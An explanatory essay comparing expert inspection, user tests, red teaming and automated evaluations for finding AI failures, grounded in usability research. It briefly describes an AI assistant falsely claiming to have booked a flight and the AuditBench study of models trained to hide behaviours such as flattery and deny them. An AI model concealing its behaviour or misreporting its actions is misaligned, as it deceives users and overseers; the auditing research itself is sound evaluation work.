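# Cheap Expert Inspection and Large-Scale Testing as Ways to Find AI Failures

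## What are the methods, and how is their success measured?

Developers look for the failures of an AI system in two broad ways. In expert inspection, a few trained people examine the system and predict or provoke its failures. In large-scale testing, software runs the system on hundreds or thousands of inputs, or a company observes how well it works for a large number of users. Interface designers faced the same choice in the late 1980s. Researchers in human–computer interaction have compared the two approaches since the early 1990s, and most of the vocabulary for judging such methods comes from their work.

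Suppose a small company has built a customer-service assistant for an airline on top of a commercial language model. It has money for a few weeks of checking before launch, and nobody knows yet how the assistant fails. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from Anthropic, advises product teams to start with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures rather than wait until they have hundreds. That is sensible, but this team has no failures to draw on and must first find some. It can pay experts to attack and examine the assistant, generate test inputs in the hope that some expose a failure, or have customers try it.

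Whichever method it uses, the team needs a list of failure modes, which are recurring ways in which a system goes wrong. For example, the assistant might invent a baggage fee whenever a customer asks about a route missing from the price list. The team can state the conditions for this error, reproduce it and repair it, which sets it apart from a single wrong fee. Five hundred failed test cases may be instances of just three failure modes, so a count of bad outputs gives little idea of how much is wrong.

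Unlike a badly named button, which is there every time someone opens the screen, an assistant's mistake may appear only once in ten answers to the same question. Anthropic therefore recommends running several trials of each task. An agent that succeeds on 75% of trials will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³). A team has to decide how often a failure must recur before adding it to the list of problems.

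### Predicting a failure and observing one

Lauesen and Musgrove (2005), in *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces versus Usability Testing*, distinguish inspection from user testing by the kind of evidence each yields. A user test finds true problems, meaning that at least one user ran into each of them, while an inspection finds potential problems, which an evaluator suspects will trouble users. They compare inspection to reading code for bugs and user testing to running it. In his 1995 lecture *Getting Usability Used*, the usability engineer Jakob Nielsen likewise defined inspection by its reliance on judgement.

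People who only look at a design can judge it very differently from people who test it on users, as a small experiment in Nielsen's *Guerrilla HCI* (1994) shows. Nielsen had redesigned a bank's account statement, and in a test with 152 people, readers of the new version answered 76% of questions about its contents correctly, against 56% for the old one. He then asked two groups of computer science students which version they would recommend, without telling them which was new. Of the 38 students who had each tested the statements on four people, 68% chose the new version and 16% the old. The other 21 students had only looked at the two designs, and they split evenly, 48% to 48%. None of the students had usability training, so experts may judge better.

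Inspecting an AI system can produce observed failures as well as predicted ones. An expert who persuades the airline assistant to reveal another passenger's booking has observed a failure and has the transcript. The expert is still only predicting that anyone else will do the same, in ordinary or hostile use, and that it will matter. This method is staffed like an inspection but provides some of the evidence that a test would.

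### The procedures

In a heuristic evaluation, evaluators judge a system against a short list of design principles, called "heuristics". Nielsen and Rolf Molich presented the method at a conference in 1990. Typical principles are that the system should show users what it is doing, use words they know and prevent errors. Each evaluator works alone and usually goes through the interface twice, first to get a general sense of it and then to study individual elements, noting each problem and the principle it violates. The team merges the lists only after everyone has finished. Evaluators rate the severity of each problem in a separate step, because stopping to rate tends to distract them from finding problems.

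Lauesen and Musgrove distinguish two ways of merging evaluators' findings. A combined list keeps every problem that any evaluator named. A common list keeps only the problems that all of them accept after discussion, and it is rarely made in practice because the negotiation takes so long. They also show how easily evaluators can find something to object to when they apply the heuristics. An old version of Microsoft Word rejected "0.5 lines" as a line spacing because it required "0.5 li", and its error message did not explain this. Lauesen and Musgrove found that five of the nine original heuristics led to an objection to this one dialogue box. An evaluator who treated every detail of a program that way would overwhelm the designer with objections.

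A cognitive walkthrough is narrower. The analysts specify a type of user, a task and the correct sequence of actions. At each step, they ask whether the user will try to achieve the right effect, notice that the correct action is available, connect that action with the effect she wants, and see after acting that she is getting closer to her goal. They then write a short account of why she would succeed or fail at that step. In the airline's case, a walkthrough of "change my flight" might show that a new customer has no way of knowing that the assistant needs her booking code first. Because the analysts follow only the correct path, they learn little about what happens after a user leaves it.

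A reviewer using a guideline checklist aims for broad coverage by comparing the system with a long list of written rules. Collections for user interfaces commonly contain about a thousand rules. Nielsen thought that number intimidating enough to put developers off, so he deliberately kept his own list to ten heuristics.

For a user test, the team recruits people from the intended audience, gives them typical tasks and records their difficulties. In the thinking-aloud version, participants also say what they are thinking as they work, so an observer who sees a participant give up may also learn what she misunderstood.

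In red teaming, people or a model deliberately try to make a system behave badly. An expert red-teamer of the airline assistant would start from an outcome the company fears, such as an unauthorised refund, and try one approach after another, keeping a full transcript of each conversation. The usual score is the attack success rate, which can be interpreted only if we know whether it is measured per attempt or per scenario. An attack that works on one try in ten has a success rate of 10% per attempt, but a red-teamer who makes ten independent tries at every scenario will succeed in about 65% of scenarios.

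An automated evaluation is a fixed or generated set of test inputs that software runs and scores. In Anthropic's terms, a task has defined inputs and success criteria, a trial is one attempt at a task, and a grader scores the result. The grader may be code, another language model or a person. For an airline's booking assistant, a good grader would check the reservation database as well as the conversation, because the assistant can write that it has booked a flight when no reservation exists.

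An A/B test is the last method used on a product because it needs live users. The company gives some users a new version and compares their behaviour, such as how many complete a booking, with that of the others. The test measures what the company ultimately cares about, but Anthropic lists drawbacks: it takes days or weeks, covers only changes that the company deploys, and gives little indication of why a metric changed.

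The cheap methods owe much of their popularity to Nielsen's campaign for "discount usability engineering", which began in 1989. Companies hardly used the recommended methods then. Nielsen cites a survey from that year in which 21% of Danish software developers knew of thinking aloud and 6% used it. He blamed the methods' perceived cost and complexity, and argued that insisting on the best methods led firms to use none. His package had three parts: very small prototypes that work only along one planned path, thinking-aloud tests with three to five users and handwritten notes instead of video, and heuristic evaluation. He estimated that it roughly halved the usability budget of a medium-sized project.

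Industry quickly adopted heuristic evaluation and small user tests. By 1994, Microsoft's usability manager listed both among the major recent changes in the company's approach. But when Nielsen surveyed people who had taken his course on inspection methods, 42 replied, and on average across the methods, only 18% used them as he had taught them. Of those who did heuristic evaluations, 35% used the recommended three to five evaluators and 15% used only one. Two studies of "heuristic evaluation" may therefore have tested different things. The same caution applies to "red teaming", which can mean anything from an afternoon of improvised testing to a long campaign.

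### Hits, misses and false alarms

The obvious way to compare methods is to count the problems each one reports, but that rewards long lists. Cockton and Woolrych (2002), in *Sale Must End*, use a better set of measures, which the researcher Andrew Sears had developed in 1997. A hit is a real problem that the method reports. A miss is a real problem that it does not report. A false alarm is a reported problem that does not trouble real users or does not occur in use. Cockton and Woolrych give the example of a misleading message in a status bar that no user ever reads: the defect is there on the screen, and it does no harm. From the three counts follow three ratios:

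- Thoroughness = hits / (hits + misses)
- Validity = hits / (hits + false alarms)
- Effectiveness = thoroughness × validity

Readers who know information retrieval will recognise thoroughness as recall and validity as precision.

Suppose that the airline assistant has exactly 20 failure modes, and that the company tries three methods on it. The figures are invented.

| Method | Reported | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Thoroughness | Validity | Effectiveness |
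|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert inspection | 15 | 9 | 11 | 6 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Automated evaluation | 40 | 12 | 8 | 28 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| User test | 6 | 6 | 14 | 0 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The user test scores highest on effectiveness, the product of thoroughness and validity, even though it finds only 6 of the 20 failure modes. The automated evaluation scores lowest but finds twice as many. Whether that ranking makes sense depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm, which the product doesn't take into account. Cockton and Woolrych note that misses can be fatal for an online shop, because its customers leave, while people who have already paid for a program mostly struggle on with it. For an AI system that can leak personal data, a miss usually does more harm than a false alarm that takes an engineer an hour to dismiss. It is safer to consider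 thoroughness and validity separately than to rely on their product.

Simple counts also give every failure equal weight. One remedy is to replace each count in the thoroughness formula with a sum of severity scores, which someone must assign by judgement. If the data leak scores 10 and the other 19 failure modes score 1 each, a method that finds only the leak has a weighted thoroughness of 10/29, or 0.34, compared with 0.05 under the plain formula.

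Merging reports from several people pushes the two ratios in opposite directions because, as Cockton and Woolrych point out, a single analyst is enough to put a real problem on the combined list or to keep a false alarm on it. Neither ratio captures the evaluator effect, the tendency of different evaluators to report different problems in the same system. Two experts who each find nine of the assistant's failure modes have the same thoroughness, even if their findings barely overlap.

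### The missing list of real failures

The invented example uses the number of real problems missed, which no team knows. Counting misses requires a full list of the real problems, and only a record of every encounter that every user has with the system would provide one. Every published figure for thoroughness or validity therefore relies on some substitute for that list.

The usual substitute is the set of failures found in a user test. Suppose the airline knows only the six failure modes from its user test, and the experts' report contains four of them. The experts' thoroughness is then calculated as 4/6, or 0.67, when the true value is 0.45, and their validity as 4/15, or 0.27, when the true value is 0.60. Five of their genuine findings are counted as false alarms because no test user happened to run into them, and the failures that both methods missed are not counted at all.

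Lauesen and Musgrove describe a hotel booking system that lacked some of the shortcuts its design rules called for. Their user tests did not reveal this as a problem because they had not included experienced users, the people shortcuts are for. An inspector who reported the missing shortcuts might well have been right, but the report would still have counted as a false alarm. Reijonen and Tarkkanen go further and argue that usability tests themselves have low reliability and low validity, because a test examines an artefact, which they regard as different in kind from the tool people use in their daily work.

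Some researchers instead pool the problems found by all the compared methods and treat every one as real. Every method then scores 1.0 on validity, so the measure can't distinguish between them. Others ask a panel of experts to assess each reported problem, but this relies on the judgement that the comparison was meant to test.

Another method is to plant failures in a model and test whether an investigator can find them. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of an open language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and trained them not to admit to it. An AI agent then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. Because the behaviours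 were planted, the researchers could be certain when the agent had missed one, which is rarely possible. However, the score doesn't penalise false alarms, since a run can succeed with nine wrong guesses.

The old objection to planting failures is that the result depends on how well the experimenters plant them, and *AuditBench* supports this objection. The tool that succeeded in 58.0% of runs overall reached 86.6% on one group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training not to confess it. Models that had learned from example conversations were harder to audit. Nobody knows which kind of planted failure, if either, resembles one that arises by accident.

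Automated evaluations record what the system did, but a grader must still classify that behaviour as a success or failure, and graders make mistakes. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test in which agents reproduce the results of published research. A researcher at the company then found that the grader marked "96.12" wrong when the correct answer was listed as "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved chance and were impossible to reproduce exactly. The score rose to 95% after these faults were fixed and the model was run in a less restrictive software framework. The new framework accounts for an unknown part of that rise, but many of the original failures were probably false alarms. Anthropic's rule is to distrust a score until someone has read some of the transcripts. Live monitoring shows what customers really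 do, but it comes with no answer key, so someone still has to decide which conversations went wrong.

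## How much do expert inspections find compared with user tests?

*User Interface Evaluation in the Real World* (Jeffries, Miller and colleagues, 1991) reported a comparison at Hewlett-Packard, which was about to release HP-VUE, a graphical interface to the UNIX operating system. Four usability specialists listed more than three times as many problems in HP-VUE as a user test with six participants revealed, in less than a fifth of the working time. The result became one of the most influential in the field.

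The specialists came from the company's research laboratories and inspected HP-VUE separately over two weeks, alongside their other work. For the user test, a usability professional observed six people who used PCs regularly but did not know UNIX. The participants spent about three hours learning the product and two hours on ten tasks. Two teams of three software engineers used the remaining methods. One team applied 62 of the company's design guidelines, and the other did a cognitive walkthrough of seven tasks. Everyone used the same report form, which defined a problem as anything that affected ease of use, "from a core dump to a misspelled word".

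The groups filed 268 reports. Three raters threw out 45 of them, mostly because the fault lay in UNIX or other underlying software, the evaluator had misunderstood something, or nobody could reproduce the problem. They also merged duplicates within each group. Seven people then rated the severity of each remaining problem from 1 (trivial) to 9 (critical).

| | Specialists' inspection | User test | Guidelines | Cognitive walkthrough |
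|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct problems | 105 | 31 | 35 | 35 |
| Among the most severe third | 28 | 18 | 12 | 9 |
| Among the least severe third | 52 | 2 | 11 | 10 |
| Mean severity | 3.59 | 4.15 | 3.61 | 3.44 |
| Person-hours | 35 | 199 | 86 | 43 |
| Severity points per person-hour | 12 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The specialists found more of the severe problems than any other group, but half of their list was trivial. The user test produced a short list with very few trivial problems. Its severity scores may be a little too high, because the raters could recognize its reports from phrases such as "users had trouble". The last row is the total of the severity ratings divided by the hours spent, including time spent learning HP-VUE. Without the learning time, the guidelines team rises to 6 points per hour, still half the specialists' rate.

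The methods also found different kinds of problems. About a quarter of all the problems were inconsistencies between parts of the system, but these made up only 6% of the user test's findings, perhaps because people working through ten tasks have little reason to compare screens. However, one participant in the user test accidentally deleted their home directory, and HP-VUE then made it impossible to log in again. Jeffries and colleagues doubted that any general guideline or walkthrough task would have exposed this failure.

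The figure of 105 pools the work of four inspectors, none of whom found more than 42 problems. They filed 121 valid reports, about 30 each, while the user test, run by one professional, found 32 problems. On average, then, one inspector reported about as many problems as the user test, but in about 9 hours rather than 199. The pooled list is long because the inspectors mostly found different problems, so merging their reports removed only 16 duplicates.

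### The dispute over the early comparisons

In *Damaged Merchandise?* (1998), the psychologists Gray and Salzman examined five influential comparisons of usability methods, including the one at Hewlett-Packard, and found serious faults in all of them. Their most general objection is that if one of three inspectors happens to be exceptionally good, the number of problems the group finds mostly reflects that person's talent, but readers will credit the method. They call this the "wildcard effect". One unusual person matters much less in a group of 10 or 20, and a standard statistical test can then check whether the methods differ by more than the people do. The Hewlett-Packard study had four independent inspectors, but only one guidelines team, one walkthrough team and one person running the user test, so nobody can tell how much a second team would have differed from the first.

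The study also gave different methods to different kinds of people, with usability specialists doing the inspection and software engineers applying the guidelines and doing the walkthrough. Two of the three engineers on the guidelines team already had 20 and 40 hours of experience with HP-VUE. The researchers did not match problems across methods, so it is unknown how many of the user test's 31 problems were also among the specialists' 105. Jeffries and colleagues called their inspection a heuristic evaluation, but the specialists relied on experience rather than on a short list of principles. Nielsen nevertheless cited the study as independent confirmation of his method.

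Some of the other comparisons were even weaker. A 1992 study by Desurvire, Kondziela and Atwood had three evaluators in each inspection group. It reported that one group named "almost twice as many" problems of certain kinds as another, based on counts of 5 against 3 and 4 against 2.

The best-designed of the five studies, Karat, Campbell and Fiegel (1992), got the opposite result to Hewlett-Packard's. It randomly assigned 48 people to user tests, individual walkthroughs or paired walkthroughs of two office programs. The user tests found 21 significant problem areas that the walkthroughs missed, and the walkthroughs found only 3 that the user tests missed. But specialists ran the user tests, while a mix of users, developers and specialists did the walkthroughs. In both studies the method run by specialists did better, so the results may be due more to who did the work than to the method they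 used.

Gray and Salzman also objected to counting problems that nobody has checked are real. They knew of only one attempt to test whether fixing the problems named in a heuristic evaluation improves a system. R. W. Bailey and colleagues (1992) rebuilt a small system called MANTEL, in which an inspection had named 29 problems. Users were no faster with a version that fixed all 29 than with one that fixed only two, which the researchers had chosen after watching five people use the original. A second experiment, with a graphical version and 43 named problems, gave the same result. Gray and Salzman took these results as a sign that heuristic evaluation may produce many more false alarms than hits.

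That inference is somewhat too strong. Each version had only five users, so the experiments could easily have missed a modest improvement. The only measure was the total time taken, which would not reveal a defect that misleads or irritates people without slowing them down.

In *Triangulation within and across HCI disciplines*, the human–computer interaction researcher Wendy Mackay accepted Gray and Salzman's criticisms but argued that no single study can rule out every rival explanation. Laboratory experiments offer more control but less realism than field studies. She therefore recommended that researchers test the same claim with several techniques, in different settings, and see whether the results agree. To show how much a single measure can hide, she described her test of a text-editor tutor that gave each participant advice on some commands when it was relevant to their task, and on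 others at effectively random moments. Participants learned both sets of commands, but all except one enjoyed the relevant advice and disliked the random kind.

An anonymous reviewer defended the original studies, complaining that Gray and Salzman had treated practical advice in the discussion sections as experimental conclusions. Gray and Salzman answered that authors should clearly separate the two, because readers will otherwise mistake opinion for findings. They also rejected the suggestion that bad information is better than none, saying they would rather rely on their own expert judgement than on information they knew to be bad. They did allow that the Hewlett-Packard study would have usefully illustrated the choices one company faced if it had been presented as a case study, which seems the right way to read it.

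*Ingredients and Meals Rather Than Recipes*, a later response by Woolrych, Hornbæk and colleagues (2011), questioned whether methods can be compared experimentally at all. It argued that a usability method is a loose collection of resources that leaves most decisions to the people using it. "User testing", for instance, does not specify whom to recruit, which tasks to set or what to record. An experiment therefore compares two particular set-ups, and separating the method's effect from the set-up's would take a series of studies. The paper cited the guidelines team at Hewlett-Packard, which found fewer than half of its problems by applying the guidelines. The team attributed 34% to earlier experience with the product and 23% to things its members noticed while checking something else.

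### Seventeen professional teams

In 2003, Robin Jeffries, who led the Hewlett-Packard study, and Rolf Molich organised a comparison with many more teams, called CUE-4 because it was the fourth in a series of comparative usability evaluations. Seventeen leading usability teams evaluated the online booking site of the Hotel Pennsylvania in New York. Eight teams inspected the site and nine ran user tests, and each could report up to 50 problems.

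Lauesen and Musgrove later analysed the results. Musgrove reduced about 600 reports to 145 distinct problems, which took a great deal of judgement. For example, she counted dark text on a dark background as one problem even when two teams had seen it on different screens. Both kinds of team had reported 72 of the problems, inspection teams alone had reported 34, and user-test teams alone 39. If the problems from the user tests stand in for the real ones, the inspections score:

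- Thoroughness = 72 / (72 + 39) = 0.65
- Validity = 72 / (72 + 34) = 0.68

These scores are for eight teams combined. Each team reported about 35 problems on average, roughly a quarter of the 145. Using the user tests as the standard is also a convention. If the inspections are the standard instead, the user tests score 0.68 for thoroughness and 0.65 for validity.

Lauesen and Musgrove wanted to know whether chance could explain the problems that only one kind of team had found. Suppose that both kinds are equally likely to detect a given problem, and that five of the 17 teams report it. Those five are then a random draw from the 17, and the probability that exactly *x* of them are user-test teams is:

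P(*x*) = C(9, *x*) × C(8, 5 − *x*) / C(17, 5)

For one problem, four of the five teams had run user tests. The formula gives a probability of C(9, 4) × C(8, 1) / C(17, 5) = 126 × 8 / 6,188, or 16%, for this split arising by chance, so it is unremarkable and doesn't show that user testing was more successful. Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*.

Lauesen and Musgrove repeated the calculation for every problem and counted the lopsided ones, where a split at least that uneven had a probability below 10%. Chance alone should have produced about 1.9 problems that leaned heavily towards user tests and 2.9 that leaned heavily towards inspections. They found 5 and 2, respectively. They concluded that the two kinds of team were equally likely to detect a given problem, but allowed that the user-test teams might have been slightly better.

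The result is weaker evidence than it sounds that the two methods perform equally well. Chance would produce an average of 1.9 lopsided problems, and a count as high as the five observed would occur only about one time in twenty. Half of the 145 problems were also reported by only one or two teams, and these can never count as lopsided because even the most uneven split is too likely to arise by chance. CUE-4 does rule out a large advantage for either method on the problems that several teams noticed. It provides little evidence about rare problems, where most of the disagreement lay. Of the 34 problems found only by inspection, 30 were reported by just one team each, as were 24 of the 39 found only in user tests.

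Inspectors also seem to have overrated the severity of problems that only they noticed. Among reports of problems serious enough to make a task fail, Lauesen and Musgrove found 31 problems that only one team had reported, 20 from inspection teams and 11 from user-test teams. If both kinds of team were equally likely to make such reports, there would be only a 3.8% chance of user-test teams accounting for so few. Lauesen and Musgrove found no significant imbalance when they counted problems of all severities, so they suspected that the inspectors' severity ratings had caused the difference.

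CUE-4 was close to a best case for inspection. The site was finished and working, so inspectors could try tasks on it as a user would. The evaluators were among the best in the profession, most of the obvious faults had probably already been fixed, and the limit of 50 discouraged long lists of trivial problems. Lauesen's rule of thumb for early designs on paper is that an inspection misses about half of the problems users will have, and about half of the problems it reports are false.

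### Why the false-alarm figures vary so much

Inspections score much worse on validity in newer comparisons. In *A Comparison of User Testing and Heuristic Evaluation methods*, Maguire and Isherwood (2019) had 16 people with some knowledge of usability inspect a shopping site and an airline booking site, while 16 ordinary users carried out tasks on the same sites. The inspectors made 298 reports covering 166 distinct problems, while the user test produced 227 reports covering only 36, since users kept running into the same ones. Only 9% of all the problems appeared on both lists. The users' problems were slightly more severe on average, at 2.02 against 1.71 on Nielsen's severity scale.

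In *To Inspect or to Test?*, Nakamura, Marques and colleagues studied a website that a Brazilian software company was building for a government traffic department. Nine computer science students inspected it using a guided checklist that one of the researchers had developed, and ten company employees took part in user tests. The inspection found 106 problems and the user tests found 41, including 21 that both methods found.

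Gray and Salzman describe a case study in which John and Mashyna (1997) compared the predictions of a cognitive walkthrough with what happened in user tests of the same program. They counted a match only when the specific problem was the same, and found just two.

| Study | Inspection | User test | Both | Thoroughness of inspection | Validity of inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUE-4 (Lauesen and Musgrove) | 106 | 111 | 72 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
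| Nakamura and colleagues | 106 | 41 | 21 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Maguire and Isherwood | 166 | 36 | about 17 | about 0.5 | about 0.1 |
| John and Mashyna | 18 | 37 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

In the first three studies, the inspectors found between half and two-thirds of the problems that users ran into. Validity varies far more, and simple arithmetic explains most of the variation. Both ratios have the number of shared problems on top, so:

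Validity = thoroughness × (problems from the user test / problems from the inspection)

Validity has to be low when the inspectors' list is much longer than the user test's, however good the inspectors are. Even if the Loughborough inspectors had found all 36 of the users' problems, their validity would have been only 36/166, or 0.22. In CUE-4, nine teams ran user tests, so the inspectors' findings were checked against a much longer list. If only one of those teams had taken part, it could have reported at most 50 problems, and the inspectors' validity could not have exceeded 50/106, or 0.47.

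The newer user tests were also narrow. The Loughborough inspectors explored the two sites freely for 41 minutes on average, while the users kept to set tasks and finished in about 20. In the Brazilian study, the link for creating an account appeared only after a click on the login button, and four of the ten users never managed to register, so they could not encounter any problems beyond that point. Many of the apparent false alarms may be real problems in places that few or no test users reached. Others are surely trivial or mistaken, but we cannot tell from these studies how many.

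The John and Mashyna figures show that measured agreement also depends heavily on the matching rule. If one method finds a confusing item in the File menu and the other finds a confusing item in the Edit menu, a researcher who matches by type will record agreement on "menu problems". John argued that this grouping makes methods appear to agree more than they do, and that developers need to know which menu item to change.

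Cockton and Woolrych observed the effect of longer lists by merging the predictions of up to 18 analysts, one analyst at a time. As the list grew, thoroughness rose more and more slowly while validity fell. The product of the two peaked at seven analysts and began to decline slightly after eight. Only one analyst had made 13 of the predictions, of which 9 were false alarms and 4 were real problems. Cockton and Woolrych report that discarding these 13 would have lowered both validity and thoroughness. They consider it safer for the analysts to meet and agree on a list, although discussion can also lead a group to drop a real problem.

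Their data also cast doubt on how much the heuristics help analysts find problems. The analysts had to name a heuristic for each prediction, and although their training materials explained when each one applied, they chose an inappropriate one in 69% of predictions. When they did link a real problem to a suitable heuristic, the problem tended to be minor or rare. Cockton and Woolrych suggest that the analysts noticed the serious problems through common sense and then picked heuristics to justify their predictions. Those problems are still real, but an inappropriate heuristic can lead developers to fix them incorrectly.

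Experts should do better than novices if the inspector's skill matters more than the checklist, but the evidence is thin and contradictory. In the 1992 study by Desurvire and her colleagues, experts doing a heuristic evaluation predicted 44% of the problems found in a user test, system designers 16% and non-experts 8%. In the Brazilian study, the novices predicted 9 of the 13 major problems that users ran into, and the more experienced inspectors only 7. Neither study had more than five inspectors in a group, so one unusually good or bad inspector could have decided the result. The guided checklist may also have helped the novices.

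### Different evaluators, different problems

The small overlap among the four specialists at Hewlett-Packard was an early example of the evaluator effect. Morten Hertzum and Niels Ebbe Jacobsen reviewed eleven studies of it in *The evaluator effect* (2003, first published in 2001). For each pair of evaluators, they divided the number of problems both reported by the number at least one reported, then averaged the results over all pairs. This average agreement ranged from 5% to 65% across the studies. The effect appeared among both novice and experienced evaluators, and for both cosmetic and severe problems.

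Even people who watch the same user test disagree about which problems it reveals, as inspectors who rely on judgement do. In *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998) gave four evaluators the same four videotaped sessions. Of the 93 problems the evaluators identified in total, only 20% were noticed by all four, and 46% were noticed by just one. They agreed more on severe problems, but still only 41% of those were noticed by all four.

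*What you get is what you see* (Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen, 2014) confirmed the effect in a larger retest with 19 experienced practitioners. Nine watched recordings of five moderated user sessions, and ten watched five unmoderated sessions. On average, a practitioner reported about a third of the problems their group reported. For problems that at least one person considered serious or critical, the share was 50% in the moderated group and 40% in the unmoderated group. Practitioners also disagreed about severity. When several people reported the same problem, one called it critical and another called it minor in 24% of moderated cases and 30% of unmoderated cases.

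User tests are therefore an inconsistent standard for judging inspections. In *Is What You See What You Get?*, a more recent study of an airline's website, Sauro, Atkins and colleagues had four evaluators watch 16 recordings of people looking for a flight from Denver to Los Angeles. After merging duplicates and removing remarks that did not describe a problem, they had 38 distinct problems, 18 of which only one evaluator had reported. Average agreement between evaluators was 41%.

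One of the four evaluators listed 14 problems, and the most experienced, who had observed more than ten thousand sessions, listed 26. Eight problems were on both lists. If we treat the shorter list as the truth, as a comparison of methods would, the most experienced evaluator gets a thoroughness of 8/14, or 0.57, and a validity of 8/26, or 0.31. These scores are only a little better than those of the Brazilian inspection, although both evaluators had watched the same sessions. A large part of what the comparisons count as inspectors' misses and false alarms would therefore appear even if we compared two evaluators' lists from the same user test.

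User tests can also produce false alarms. One of the airline evaluators wrote that it was unclear why the site labelled certain flights as "recommended", but none of the 16 participants had mentioned this. The evaluator had found the label confusing while watching and included this, effectively an inspection finding, in the user test results. Lauesen and Musgrove's principle that user tests reveal true problems holds only if observers report what the users experienced.

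Hertzum and Jacobsen traced the disagreement between evaluators to three kinds of vagueness. Evaluators have no precise account of the users' goals, so they examine different tasks. The procedures leave so much open that evaluators fall back on their own habits and first impressions. Without a clear criterion for what counts as a problem, they can report almost anything. Tighter instructions might reduce the disagreement, but Hertzum and Jacobsen did not think anyone could eliminate it. Their simplest advice was to use more than one evaluator.

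All of this evidence concerns user interfaces, but the evaluator effect is likely to carry over to people who read an AI system's transcripts, because they too look at a record of an interaction and decide which parts were failures. One person reading the airline assistant's conversations might list every unnecessary question it asks, while another might list only its false statements about fares. A written definition of failure would resolve that difference, but a reader who doesn't know the fares still couldn't tell when an answer about them is wrong.

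## How many evaluators, users or test runs are enough?

Evaluators notice different problems, so adding people to a team uncovers more of them, but each new person mostly repeats what others have reported. The best-known advice is to test five users, who will supposedly find about 85% of the problems. *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* (Nielsen and Landauer, 1993) fitted the formula behind this advice to data from 11 evaluations of user interfaces. The same formula, with test runs in place of users, gives the number of conversations needed to catch a rare AI failure, and it goes wrong for the same reasons as it does with users.

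### The discovery formula

Suppose that an interface has *N* problems and that one evaluator has the same chance λ, the detection probability, of finding each of them. The evaluator misses a given problem with probability 1 − λ. If evaluators work independently, *i* of them all miss it with probability (1 − λ)ⁱ, so at least one finds it with probability 1 − (1 − λ)ⁱ. Adding this up over all *N* problems gives the expected number found:

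Found(*i*) = *N*(1 − (1 − λ)ⁱ)

Each new person finds a fraction λ of the problems that earlier people missed. With the averages from the 11 studies, λ = 0.31 and *N* = 41, the first person finds about 13 problems, the second adds 9 and the third adds 6.

The curve fitted the data closely, but λ varied widely. It was 0.12 in a user test of an office suite. In heuristic evaluations of a telephone banking system, it was 0.21 for people without usability training, 0.38 for usability specialists, and 0.58 for specialists who also knew that kind of interface.

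With the mean λ of 0.31, the formula predicts that five users will find 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%, of the problems, which is the source of the 85% rule. At λ = 0.12, five users would find only 47%, and a team would need 15 to reach 85%. At λ = 0.58, three would be enough. A team that applies the rule therefore assumes that its product's λ is close to the average for a few interfaces from around 1990.

A team can instead estimate λ and *N* from its own first two evaluations. The formula gives Found(1) = *N*λ and Found(2) = *N*λ(2 − λ), and dividing one by the other leads to:

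- λ = 2 − Found(2)/Found(1)
- *N* = Found(1)/λ

Suppose two experts each find nine failure modes in the airline assistant, and three are the same, so their combined list has 15. Then λ = 2 − 15/9 = 0.33 and *N* = 27. Ecologists use the same reasoning, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They mark the first catch and see how many marked animals are in the second catch. Here, the first expert found a third of the second expert's failure modes, so she probably found about a third of all the failure modes.

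The estimate depends heavily on the overlap. If the team decides that one more pair of entries describes the same fault, *N* falls from 27 to 20. If it rejects one of the three matches, *N* rises to about 41. Nielsen and Landauer called estimates from two or three people highly variable. With four people, the standard deviation of the estimated *N* was 21% of the number of problems observed. It was 9% with six people and 5% with ten.

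### How many were worth paying for

Nielsen and Landauer also calculated when another evaluator or user stops being worth the cost. For a medium-large project, they assumed that finding a problem was worth $15,000 at 1993 prices. A user test cost $3,000 plus $1,000 per user, and a heuristic evaluation cost $4,000 plus $600 per evaluator.

With the average λ and *N*, the 15th user finds about 0.07 of a problem (41 × 0.31 × 0.69¹⁴), worth $1,057, which is slightly more than the user costs. The 16th is worth only $729. The same calculation justifies 16 heuristic evaluators, because each costs less than a user. If a problem is worth only $1,000, as it might be in a small in-house program, the best numbers fall to seven users or nine evaluators.

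The ratio of benefits to costs peaks much earlier, at 3.2 users or 4.4 evaluators. Nielsen and Landauer suggested these as rough numbers for each version of a design that a team will revise and test again. Repairs often introduce new problems, so it makes little sense to search one version exhaustively. If producing each new version costs another $20,000, the ratio peaks at 6.7 users or 7.9 evaluators. Nielsen later recommended splitting 15 users into three rounds of five, with repairs in between. Five users was thus a sensible size for one round of testing, but many people thought it was enough to find nearly every problem.

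### The five-user dispute

Small tests soon turned out to work much worse on web shops. Perfetti's *Eight is Not Enough* describes a test by User Interface Engineering, Jared Spool's research firm, in which 18 people bought CDs from an online music store. The researchers expected the first eight users to reveal 85% of the problems, but new ones kept appearing, some of them serious, and the 18 users found 247 in total. The firm estimated that the site had more than 600 problems and that finding them all would take 90 users.

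Perfetti reports that the first five users found 35% of "all usability problems". This must mean 35% of the 247 problems found, because 35% of the estimated total of 600 would be 210. That would leave only 37 for the later users, who each added more than five new ones. The first five users therefore found only about 14% of the estimated total, which is an extrapolation and could be far off.

Spool and Schroeder, in *Testing web sites* (2001), had 49 users do the same task on four live sites and also got results that differed sharply from the earlier rules of thumb. An article in the SIGCHI Bulletin (2001) suggested that the tasks might explain the difference. Usability tests had traditionally used well-defined tasks, but in the music store no two shoppers looked for the same product, so they ran into different obstacles. A chatbot's users have even more freedom because they can type anything,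 so the music store is probably a better guide to testing an AI assistant than the office programs of 1990.

The number of problems found also depends on which five people take part. In *Beyond the five-user assumption* (2003), Faulkner tested 60 users and drew random groups from them. The average group of five found about 85% of the problems, as the rule predicts, but some found 99% and others only 55%. The worst group of ten found 80%, and the worst group of 20 found 95%. A company that tests only once can't tell whether it has drawn a good group or a bad one.

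### Unequal detection probabilities

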